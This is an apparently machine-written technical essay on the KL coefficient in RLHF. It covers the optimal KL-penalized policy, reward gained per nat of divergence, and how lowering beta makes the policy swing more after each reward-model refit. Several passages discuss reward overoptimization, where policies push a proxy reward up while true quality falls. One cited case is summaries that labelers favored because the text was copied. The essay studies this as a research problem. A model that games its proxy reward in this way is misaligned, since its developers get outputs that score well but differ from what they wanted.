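# Lowering the KL coefficient: more reward, weaker stability guarantees

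## Reward models, KL penalties and repeated refitting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of adjusting a language model to people's judgments. A developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text and asks people which of its responses they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this score the reward and the language model the policy. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response.

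Without a constraint, this training pushes the policy toward any output that scores well, including nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The weight on this penalty is called the KL coefficient, or beta. Lowering beta increases the reward, but it also makes the policy change more sharply each time the developer replaces the reward model with a newer one, which developers of large systems do many times.

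### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People are poor at giving consistent absolute marks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found this in early experiments and asked labelers to choose the best of four responses instead. Most later work uses pairs, and the usual statistical model for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that only the gap between two scores matters for the choice:

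P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means people pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means they pick it 95% of the time. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the average of −ln P(chosen beats rejected). A pair contributes 0.31 to this loss if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

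The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding a constant to every score for the same prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A high score therefore means only that a response is better than the alternatives for that prompt.

The fitted score is a proxy for the true reward, the quality that the developer actually wants, and the two can differ for several reasons. Labels are noisy. On four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers in Ziegler's team agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their hired labelers only 38% to 46% of the time. Labelers may also favor the wrong thing. In the same experiments, policies trained to summarize copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, yet labelers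 preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking mainly for copying, which is quick to do. Training had therefore produced summaries that the labelers chose but that differed from what the researchers had in mind.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization, in which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls, from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy improves on the proxy even for new prompts, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of true reward.

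Experimenters can't measure true reward directly, so they often use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and train smaller proxy reward models on its choices. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 70 million and 160 million. Experimenters train the policy on a proxy and track its scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The weakness of this method is that the gold model is itself a neural network trained on preference data, so it and the proxies may share blind spots that people do not have.

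### The objective and its solution

Write π for the policy in training and π_ref for the reference policy, the model from which the penalty measures distance. The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, a language model that has learned from example answers but not yet from rewards. The developer looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r] − beta × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r] is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given prompt is

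KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

with the sum running over all responses y. In words, it is the average, over responses that the trained policy produces, of the log of how much more probable they have become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each with probability 0.5. After training, the policy gives A with probability 0.9. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. A policy that always answers A would have a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence is much larger when the policy shifts to an answer that the reference policy rarely gives. If A had started at 1%, always answering A would give a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Real responses have many tokens (the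 word fragments that a model writes one at a time), and the log ratios add up over them. Ziegler and colleagues held their policies at 6 nats in one task and 10 in another, for continuations of about 24 tokens. At 10 nats the log ratio averages 10, which corresponds to responses about 22,000 times as probable as they were before training.

A second measure of distance is total variation, the largest difference in probability that two policies assign to any set of responses. In the example it is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Total variation never exceeds 1, whereas KL divergence has no upper limit. Developers penalize KL divergence, but total variation is more convenient for measuring how much a policy changes from one round of training to the next.

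According to Ziegler and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which they had not asked labelers to judge. Lambert describes the penalty as the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026.

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt the best policy is

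π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/beta) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is thus the reference policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. The proof is short. Substituting π* into the objective and rearranging gives, for any policy π,

E[r] − beta × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = beta × ln Z − beta × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π = π* is optimal.

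In the two-answer example, let A have reward 1 and B reward 0. The optimal policy answers A 73% of the time at beta = 1, 88% at beta = 0.5, and 98% at beta = 0.25. As beta grows very large, the policy stays at the reference. As beta approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy can produce. The arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores doesn't affect the optimal policy because it cancels against Z.

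Rewards and beta enter the formula only as the ratio r/beta, so doubling both gives the same policy. A coefficient of 0.03 in one paper and 0.0001 in another are therefore comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale. Training also only approximates the optimum. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with an estimate of π*, they found a significant gap after 2 million training samples, which longer training largely closed.

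### Why developers refit

A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses from an earlier policy. Optimization then changes the policy, and the new policy produces kinds of responses that were not in the reward model's training data. The remedy is the refitting loop, in which developers deploy the current policy, collect new judgments on its outputs, refit the reward model, optimize the policy against it, and start over.

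Refitting the reward model during training is as old as RLHF for language models. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times during a run, as new labels arrived for the current policy's outputs. In summarization, labelers preferred the result to that of a policy trained on a single initial batch of comparisons for about two articles in three. In the simpler style tasks, refitting made no difference. Because labeling, reward model training and policy training all ran at once, a bug anywhere broke the whole run and poor labeling was discovered too late, so the team recommended working in separate batches. The loop is usually run that way today. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated reward models and policies roughly every week and sent the new policies back to crowdworkers, partly to gather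 comparisons among very good responses, which earlier policies had seldom produced. At Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, took a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025. They describe choosing a step size large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid overfitting to the current reward models, a description that also fits the choice of beta well.

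Even a very large first batch of comparisons would not remove the need to refit the reward model, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume, realistically, that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgment exactly. The best available fit is then a compromise that depends on the responses in the data. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to one stretch of a curve, more points from that stretch fix the line more precisely but do not reduce its error further along the curve.

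*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible reward model, the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that generated the comparisons. Circular preferences are one way this can happen. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces all three preferences, and the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs are compared most often.

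The policy depends on the reward model, and the refitted reward model depends on the policy. Each refit therefore changes the policy, which changes the data and gives the developer a reason to refit again. A single refit would be enough if the refitted reward model did not depend on the policy.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), gives a theory of such loops, in which predictions change what they predict. Their example is a bank that estimates a high risk of default for an applicant and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe a navigation system that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers leaving a concert that the route jams. In both cases, the usual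 response is to retrain on the new data, but the new predictions then change the outcomes again.

In RLHF, the reward model is the predictor, since it predicts which response people will choose, and the policy takes the place of the population that reacts. A new reward model changes what the policy writes, and those responses become the data for the next reward model. Unlike a bank, which cannot decide how strongly applicants respond to its credit model, a developer sets the policy's responsiveness directly through beta.

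Whether such a loop settles depends on whether one full round of it is a contraction, meaning a map that brings any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor below one. A toy case from Perdomo and colleagues makes this concrete. A model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a single feature, and its one parameter is the strength of the link between the two. People act on the prediction, so the real strength is 0.2 plus a quarter of whatever strength the deployed model assumes (the figures are illustrative). Starting from 0 and retraining each time on the data that result, the parameter runs

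0, 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625, 0.2656, …

and closes in on 0.2667. Each step leaves a quarter of the remaining distance. A start at 1 leads to the same place, by way of 0.45 and 0.3125. This is Banach's fixed point theorem at work: repeating a contraction always leads to one and the same point. If the factor were 1.5 instead of a quarter, each round would widen the distance and the sequence would run away.

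The limit, 0.2667, is a performatively stable point, meaning that the model is already optimal for the data its own deployment produces, so refitting leaves it unchanged. In RLHF, a reward model is performatively stable if it stays the same after the developer optimizes a policy against it, collects comparisons on that policy's outputs and refits it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches such a point when the model's effect on the data is weak enough.

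A stable point is not necessarily the best one. In the toy case, a parameter of 0.4 would give a lower prediction error once deployed, but retraining moves the parameter away from that value. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected after deployment never contradict the model, even though a better model may exist. A convergence guarantee for RLHF therefore establishes that the loop will settle, but not how high the true reward will be when it does.

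The theory also matches practice only loosely in places. The basic framework assumes that deploying the same model twice yields the same data, which holds when every round trains the policy afresh from the same reference. Some of the set-ups that Wolf and colleagues tested instead start each round from the previous policy, or pool the comparisons from all rounds so far. The results of a round then depend on earlier rounds in ways that the basic framework leaves out.

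Beta controls how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the reward model. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and a refit turns a reward lead of 0.1 for the first into a lead of 0.1 for the second. The predicted share of people choosing the first answer drops from 52.5% to 47.5%. The optimal policy's probability of giving the first answer falls by the same amount at beta = 1, but at beta = 0.05 it falls from 88% to 12%, and the next batch of comparisons comes from a very different policy. In general, the shift in total variation is at most 1/(2 beta) times the largest change in the reward. A lower beta also lets the policy collect more reward from any given reward model, although past some distance from the reference the true reward may stop following the proxy. This raises the questions of how far a developer can lower beta to gain reward before the policy reacts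 too strongly for any proof that repeated refitting will settle, and whether lowering it further does harm in practice.

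## How much reward a lower coefficient buys per nat

Lowering beta raises both the average reward and the KL divergence. For the optimal policy, a short calculation gives both changes and shows that beta equals the marginal reward per nat of divergence. The calculation doesn't use the true reward, so the gains it gives are in proxy reward.

### Beta as a price

For a single prompt, the constant Z in the optimal policy is the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(t × r(y)) over all responses, where t = 1/beta grows as the KL penalty weakens. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that differentiating ln Z with respect to t gives E[r], the average reward under the optimal policy. Differentiating again gives Var(r), the variance of the reward under that policy, so E[r] rises at the rate Var(r) as t grows.

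The divergence follows from the same quantities. The log ratio of the two policies is t × r − ln Z, so K = t × E[r] − ln Z, and its derivative in t is t × Var(r). Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, state both rates in this form. Since t changes by −1/beta² for each unit of beta, they become

dE[r]/d(beta) = −Var(r) / beta²

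dK/d(beta) = −Var(r) / beta³

and dividing the first by the second leaves

dE[r]/dK = beta

At beta = 0.1, the optimal policy moves away from the reference policy until the gain in expected reward falls to 0.1 per additional nat of KL divergence. Lowering beta to 0.05 lets it continue until the gain falls to 0.05, so the added nats yield between 0.05 and 0.1 units of reward each. Each further cut therefore adds less reward per nat than the one before.

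The prompt with two equally likely answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, shows the decline. Lowering beta from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.15 to the average reward and 0.22 nats to the divergence, or 0.69 reward per nat. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 0.10 reward for another 0.28 nats, or 0.37 per nat.

The exchange rate of beta units of reward per nat also holds for policies that fall short of the exact optimum. Once training has converged, the gradient of the average reward equals beta times the gradient of the divergence, so any small change to the network trades reward against divergence at that rate. If a developer limits the divergence instead of setting a coefficient, beta is the Lagrange multiplier on that limit, which is the extra reward per nat from raising the limit slightly.

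The average return per nat is higher than the marginal one. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the optimal policy's total gain over the reference:

gain = beta × (KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*))

The proof is to average the log ratio t × r − ln Z over the optimal policy's responses and over the reference policy's, then subtract the second average from the first. The second divergence is positive whenever the two policies differ, so the gain then exceeds beta × K. Dividing the total gain by the total divergence therefore overestimates the reward from the next nat.

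### When rewards follow a normal distribution

Suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The optimal policy multiplies this bell curve by e^(r/beta). Completing the square in the exponent shows that the result is another bell curve with the same variance, centered at σ²/beta. The gain and the divergence are then

gain = σ²/beta

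K = σ²/(2 × beta²)

and eliminating beta gives gain = σ√(2K). With σ = 1:

| beta | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Reward per nat since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 (from the reference) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 0.14 |

When rewards are normally distributed, halving beta doubles the reward gain and quadruples the KL divergence, so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. The total gain per nat is always 2 × beta, twice the marginal gain per nat. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their exact formula as disproving the square-root scaling that earlier experiments had suggested, but for normal rewards the formula gives exactly that scaling. It shows only that the scaling doesn't hold for all reward distributions.

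Because the optimal policy depends on the ratio of reward to beta, the same coefficient moves the policy further on some prompts than on others. At beta = 0.5, the optimal policy moves 8 nats on a prompt where σ = 2 and half a nat where σ = 0.5. A single coefficient makes the marginal reward per nat equal across prompts, and most of the divergence occurs on the prompts where the reward model's scores vary most.

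It is harder to say how far real rewards follow the bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, scored 16,000 outputs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with the Starling reward model. The scores looked approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. A sample that size rarely goes beyond four standard deviations, which is the gain at beta = 0.25. The last row of the table relies on responses ten standard deviations above the mean, which the reference policy would write about once in 10²³ attempts, too rarely for any sample to show whether the bell curve extends that far.

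### The square-root ceiling

The normal case turns out to be the most favorable one in a wide class. Let m be the average reward under the reference policy. The reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

E_ref[e^(t(r − m))] ≤ e^(t²σ²/2) for every number t

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. Roughly, extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. Any reward that stays within an interval of length w qualifies, with σ = w/2. For such rewards, no policy at divergence K from the reference can gain more than σ√(2K).

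The proof starts from the entropy inequality, which holds for any policy π and any function f of the response:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln E_ref[e^f]

This is the identity behind the optimal policy, with beta = 1 and f in place of the reward. The two sides differ by a KL divergence, which is never negative. Now let f be t × (r − m) for some positive t. The left side becomes t times the gain, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits the last term to t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

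gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The inequality holds for every positive t, so the best bound comes from the t that minimizes the right side, t = √(2K)/σ. Each of the two terms then equals σ√(K/2), so the bound is σ√(2K).

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this argument and traces the square root to a problem in statistics. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) bounds how much a researcher overstates a result, on average, by choosing which of many noisy estimates to report. The bound is σ√(2I), where I is how much the choice depends on the noise, in nats. If the researcher reports the largest of m independent normal estimates, I is ln m, and the bound becomes nearly exact as m grows. Optimizing a policy is similar because it also selects responses for their high scores.

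Mroueh (2024) applied the bound to language models in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* and stressed that a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. Only a different distribution of rewards under the reference policy can raise the bound. If the upper tail is somewhat fatter than a normal distribution's, the bound gains a term proportional to K in addition to the square-root term. Kwa and colleagues prove that no such bound exists for truly heavy-tailed rewards.

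Close to the reference policy, the ceiling is also a good estimate of what the optimal policy gains. Choi and colleagues derive an approximation for small divergences which, applied to the proxy reward itself, reads

gain ≈ σ√(2K) + (σ × skewness / 3) × K

with σ now the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. A longer tail on the low side, like the one in the Starling scores, makes the skewness negative and pulls the gain below the square root. They checked their approximation mainly up to 0.1 nats, far below the 6 to 10 nats at which Ziegler and colleagues held their policies, so it describes only the start of the curve.

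Experiments at larger divergences roughly agree. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized language models against proxy reward models of many sizes and found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly linearly with √K. However, they found no simple formula that fit the proxy scores satisfactorily, and a straight line in √K did not fit the best-of-n results well.

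### Saturation

If the reward has a maximum, the gain cannot keep rising with the square root of the divergence. Suppose the best response to a prompt has probability p under the reference policy. As beta approaches zero, the gain levels off at the best response's reward minus the reference policy's average reward, and the divergence levels off at ln(1/p).

Both derivatives contain the variance of the reward under the current policy, which approaches zero once nearly all the probability sits on one response. With two answers worth 1 and 0, the variance shrinks roughly as e^(−1/beta) as beta falls, which soon outweighs the division by beta² or beta³. The gain in reward is 0.48 at beta = 0.25 and 0.49995 at beta = 0.1, out of a possible 0.5. Halving beta from 0.1 to 0.05 adds less than 0.0001, but it doubles 1/(2 × beta), the bound on how far the policy can shift for each unit of change in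 the reward model. Lowering beta on a saturated prompt therefore weakens the stability guarantee and adds almost no reward.

Reward saturates much later for long responses, because any particular one is extremely improbable. Kwa and colleagues searched for the token sequences that the Starling model would score highest. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs, and the Llama model assigns it a probability of e^(−1,340). A policy that always produced this sequence would be 1,340 nats from the reference and gain 1.9 in reward. At 10 nats, reward is therefore still rising on most open-ended prompts, but it may already have reached its maximum on prompts with a few short answers.

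### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

A developer can also raise the reward without any training, by drawing n responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest score. This procedure, called best-of-n sampling, has a simple divergence formula:

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given one. For a random response, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a u below some value only if all n draws do, so its density is n × u^(n−1). The log ratio between best-of-n and the reference is then ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. For the best of n draws, ln u averages −1/n, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

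For n = 1,000 the result is 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried, it is 10.0. The divergence grows slowly because each doubling of n adds at most 0.69 nats. Reaching the 50 nats in the last row of the table would take about 10²² samples.

The formula is exact if rewards vary continuously and no two responses have the same reward. Otherwise it is an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed this for models with finitely many possible responses in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, correcting several earlier papers that had treated the formula as an equality. Mroueh extended the bound to more general settings. The error arises when the same response appears more than once among the n draws. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so for n = 1,000 it is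 reliable when every response is much rarer than one in a million. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short ones often don't. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000.

Best-of-n comes close to the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence. If rewards are normal with σ = 1, the best of 1,000 responses scores 3.24 on average, and the maximum at the same divergence, 5.9 nats, is 3.44. The optimal policy at that divergence has a beta of about 0.29, so another 0.69 nats would raise its average reward by roughly 0.2. Doubling n to 2,000 adds about 0.69 nats and raises the best-of-n average by about the same amount.

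Monteiro Paes and colleagues found the same result with real reward models. They drew 10,000 responses per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter summarization model and a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and reweighted them to estimate the largest possible gain in reward for values of beta from 0.01 to 10. Best-of-n was at or near this limit at every divergence. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, stayed well below it, even after an extensive search over their settings. An estimate from 10,000 samples cannot extend past ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and misses any high-scoring response too rare to appear among them. The true limit may therefore be higher at large divergences, and the two algorithms may fall further short of it.

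Choi and colleagues saw a similar shortfall much closer to the reference. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization, which learns from preferred and rejected responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. At an average KL divergence of 0.04 nats, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting of the same candidate responses would have achieved. Trained policies thus tend to use more nats to reach a given reward than the formulas for the optimal policy imply.

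They measured that gain on a second reward model not used in training, so it depended on how well the two models agreed. The gain in true reward likewise depends on how well it agrees with the proxy reward. The last nat of KL raises the true reward by beta × Cov(true reward, proxy reward) / Var(proxy reward), with both terms computed under the current policy. This is negative if, among the responses the policy now produces, those with higher proxy rewards tend to be worse.

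## How a lower coefficient makes the policy more sensitive to the reward

A lower beta makes the optimal policy change more when the reward model changes. The policy sensitivity constant, L, is the largest shift in the policy, measured in total variation, per unit of maximum change in the reward. For the optimal KL-penalized policy, L equals 1/(2 × beta).

### From a change in reward to a change in policy

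Take two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, whose scores for any response differ by at most delta. With the same reference policy and the same beta, they lead to optimal policies π₁ and π₂. The reference probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two policies, which leaves

ln(π₁(y)/π₂(y)) = (r₁(y) − r₂(y))/beta − ln(Z₁/Z₂)

The first term lies between −delta/beta and delta/beta. The second does too, because Z is the average of e^(r/beta) over the reference policy's responses, and switching from r₂ to r₁ multiplies each value in that average by a factor between e^(−delta/beta) and e^(delta/beta). The absolute value of the log ratio is therefore at most 2 × delta/beta.

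The second term is also the same for every response, so the log ratio varies only with the first term. All its values lie within an interval of length w = 2 × delta/beta.

Hoeffding's lemma turns this interval into a bound on the KL divergence. For any random quantity X that stays within an interval of length w, the lemma states that

ln E[e^(X − E[X])] ≤ w²/8

Let X be −ln(π₁(y)/π₂(y)), with y drawn from π₁. The average of e^X is then the sum of π₂(y) over all responses, which is 1, and −E[X] is the KL divergence of π₁ from π₂. The left side is exactly that divergence, so

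KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) ≤ w²/8 = delta²/(2 × beta²)

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that total variation is at most √(KL/2). Substituting gives

total variation ≤ delta/(2 × beta)

If a refit changes rewards by up to delta = 0.05, the bound is 0.25 at beta = 0.1. At beta = 0.02 it is 1.25, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. The bound is informative only when delta is less than twice beta.

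Only the spread of the reward changes matters, because a constant added to every reward cancels. If a refit raises some rewards by up to delta and lowers none, the changes span an interval half as long, and the bound falls to delta/(4 × beta).

### The exact worst case

Two answers are enough to show that the constant cannot be smaller. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often, and a refit turns a lead of delta for B into a lead of delta for A, raising A's reward by delta and lowering B's by the same amount. The probability of A rises from 1/(1 + e^(delta/beta)) to 1/(1 + e^(−delta/beta)). The difference is

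tanh(delta/(2 × beta))

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its argument for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones. For small changes the shift is therefore almost exactly delta/(2 × beta), and no constant below 1/(2 × beta) would cover it. At beta = 0.02 and delta = 0.05, where the bound gives 1.25, the exact shift is about 0.85.

Adding more possible responses does not make the worst case worse. Total variation is the change in probability of some set S of responses. The ratio π₁(S)/π₂(S) is a weighted average of the ratios for the individual responses in S, so its logarithm stays within the same interval of length w. The same holds for the responses outside S. The log odds of S therefore change by at most w, as the log odds of A do in the example.

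On an open-ended prompt, A can be a broad class of responses. Suppose a refit raises the reward of every long answer by 0.05 and lowers the reward of every short answer by the same amount. The share of long answers can then go from 38% to 62% at beta = 0.1, and from 8% to 92% at beta = 0.02.

### The same bound as a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy uses the same mathematics to limit how much an output reveals about any one record. An algorithm with random output is ε-differentially private if changing one record in its data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A standard way to achieve this is the exponential mechanism, which chooses an output with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the optimal KL-penalized policy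 is an exponential mechanism weighted by the reference policy. If one record can change the fitted reward by at most delta, a response sampled from the policy is (2 × delta/beta)-differentially private, whatever the reference policy. With a lower beta, a response can therefore reveal more about any one labeler's choice.

They also show that more data can offset a lower beta. For reward models that are linear in known features, and comparisons that cover all of those features well, the privacy loss for a single label is proportional to 1/(n × beta), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving beta requires twice as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee. This result doesn't carry over directly to the refitting loop, because a refit may replace the whole dataset instead of one label, so delta need not shrink as n grows. The guarantee also covers only one sampled response, and the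 loss for T responses can be T times as large.

Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, found that the exponential mechanism's log ratios fit in an interval of length ε, whereas ε-differential privacy alone allows them to range from −ε to ε. Using the wider interval would quadruple the bound on KL divergence and double the bound on total variation, giving L ≤ 1/beta. A developer relying on this looser constant would need twice the beta for the same convergence guarantee.

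Cesar and Rogers (2020), in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating*, combine the stricter condition with Hoeffding's lemma, as in the derivation above. They also restate a formula by Dong and colleagues for the total privacy loss over many rounds, which for one round reduces to the same hyperbolic tangent. For KL divergence, Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, prove that the exact worst case is

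w/(e^w − 1) + ln((e^w − 1)/w) − 1

Again a pair of distributions over two outcomes reaches it. For small w the formula is close to w²/8, but for large w it grows only about as fast as w itself. With delta = 0.05, the bounds compare with the exact values as follows:

| beta | Total variation: bound | Total variation: exact worst case | KL in nats: bound | KL in nats: exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
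| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 3.13 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 2.50 | 0.99 | 12.50 | 6.70 |

The bounds are nearly exact when delta is no larger than beta. When beta is smaller than delta, they overstate the change, but the exact values are still large, since by beta = 0.01 one refit can replace almost the entire output of the policy.

### The response to a particular refit

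An actual refit may move the policy far less than the worst case. Suppose the reward changes from r to r + s × h, where h(y) gives the direction of the change for each response and s its size. Differentiating the log of the optimal policy with respect to s gives (h(y) − E[h])/beta. For any feature f of the responses, such as their length, it follows that

dE[f]/ds = Cov(f, h)/beta

with the covariance taken over the current policy's responses. If the change in reward is unrelated to length, the average length does not respond at first order, however low beta is.

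This formula also gives the constant 1/(2 × beta), but multiplies it by the standard deviation of the reward change, SD(h), instead of the largest change. Let f be 1 for responses in some set and 0 for the rest. Its standard deviation is at most 1/2, so the probability of the set changes at a rate of at most SD(h)/(2 × beta). A refit might change rewards by up to 0.05, but the changes might have a standard deviation of only 0.01 over the responses that the policy writes. At beta = 0.1, the estimate of the largest change in the set's probability is then 0.05 instead of 0.25. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) makes a similar substitution in a bound on the KL divergence between the optimal policies for a true and an estimated reward. It replaces the largest difference between the rewards with a reward-error term, but the bound then has extra factors that depend on the two policies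 and the reference.

If only one response's reward changes, the formula becomes π(y) × (1 − π(y))/beta. The sensitivity is largest when the response has probability 0.5 and close to zero when the policy almost always or almost never gives it. A lower beta can therefore make the policy steadier on some prompts. Suppose A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's and a refit cuts the difference to 0.1. The probability of A falls from 88% to 73% at beta = 0.1, but only from 99.995% to 99.3% at beta = 0.02. On two-answer prompts, lowering beta thus concentrates the sensitivity where the rewards are nearly tied.

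### Jumps at ties

With no penalty, L is infinite. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows this for a model that chooses one token at a time to maximize its total reward. A token's value is the total reward the model can expect if it picks that token and then continues optimally. An unpenalized optimal policy uses only the set of tokens with the highest value. A small change in the reward function changes the values only slightly, but it can abruptly remove tokens from that set.

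The proof takes a point in the text where m tokens tie for the highest value, raises the value of one of them by a tiny amount, and works backward to the reward function that produces the new values. This reward function differs from the old one by less than twice that amount, so the two can be arbitrarily close, but the raised token is now the only optimal choice. A policy that split its probability evenly among the tied tokens shifts by (m − 1)/m in total variation, which is 0.5 for two tokens and 0.9 for ten. A policy that always chose one of the other tied tokens switches completely to the raised one.

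Such ties are common when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, because every response that reaches a correct answer gets the same score. Learned reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, but a near tie has the same effect if refitting the model changes the scores by more than the gap between them.

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy shifts gradually between responses as their rewards change, rather than jumping to the one with the highest reward. Responses with equal rewards keep the proportions they have under the reference policy, and a reward lead of g multiplies a response's odds against another by e^(g/beta). If the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the probability of one rises from 12% to 88% as its reward lead goes from -2 × beta to 2 × beta. That shift takes a reward change of 0.4 at beta = 0.1 and 0.08 at beta =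 0.02.

Xu describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker, but the continuity proof concerns entropy regularization, which gives the policy a bonus for spreading its probability over many tokens. This is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. With weight alpha on the bonus, the probabilities for the next token shift in total variation by at most

1/(2 × alpha × (1 − gamma))

times the largest change in the reward. The discount factor gamma, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count, and 1/(1 − gamma) allows for a change in the reward at every token. When gamma is 0 the constant reduces to 1/(2 × alpha), with an even split again as the worst case. RLHF usually gives one reward for a whole response, so the derivation above can treat the response as a single choice and avoid the extra factor.

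Xu also ran perturbation experiments on a 72-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text. Training used prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each. Two runs differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model, yet the resulting models performed quite differently across safety and human-value benchmarks not used in training. A third run kept the first run's reward models but left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Its results also differed substantially from the first run's.

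The KL coefficient in these runs was 0.001, so L is 500 and the bound is uninformative for any change in reward above 0.002. Large shifts in the policy are therefore compatible with the theory, but the experiments test it only weakly. Xu does not report how much the modified reward model's scores changed, compares one model per condition, and does not vary the KL coefficient. Xu also acknowledges that random sampling during training makes runs differ and that there was no systematic quantitative test.

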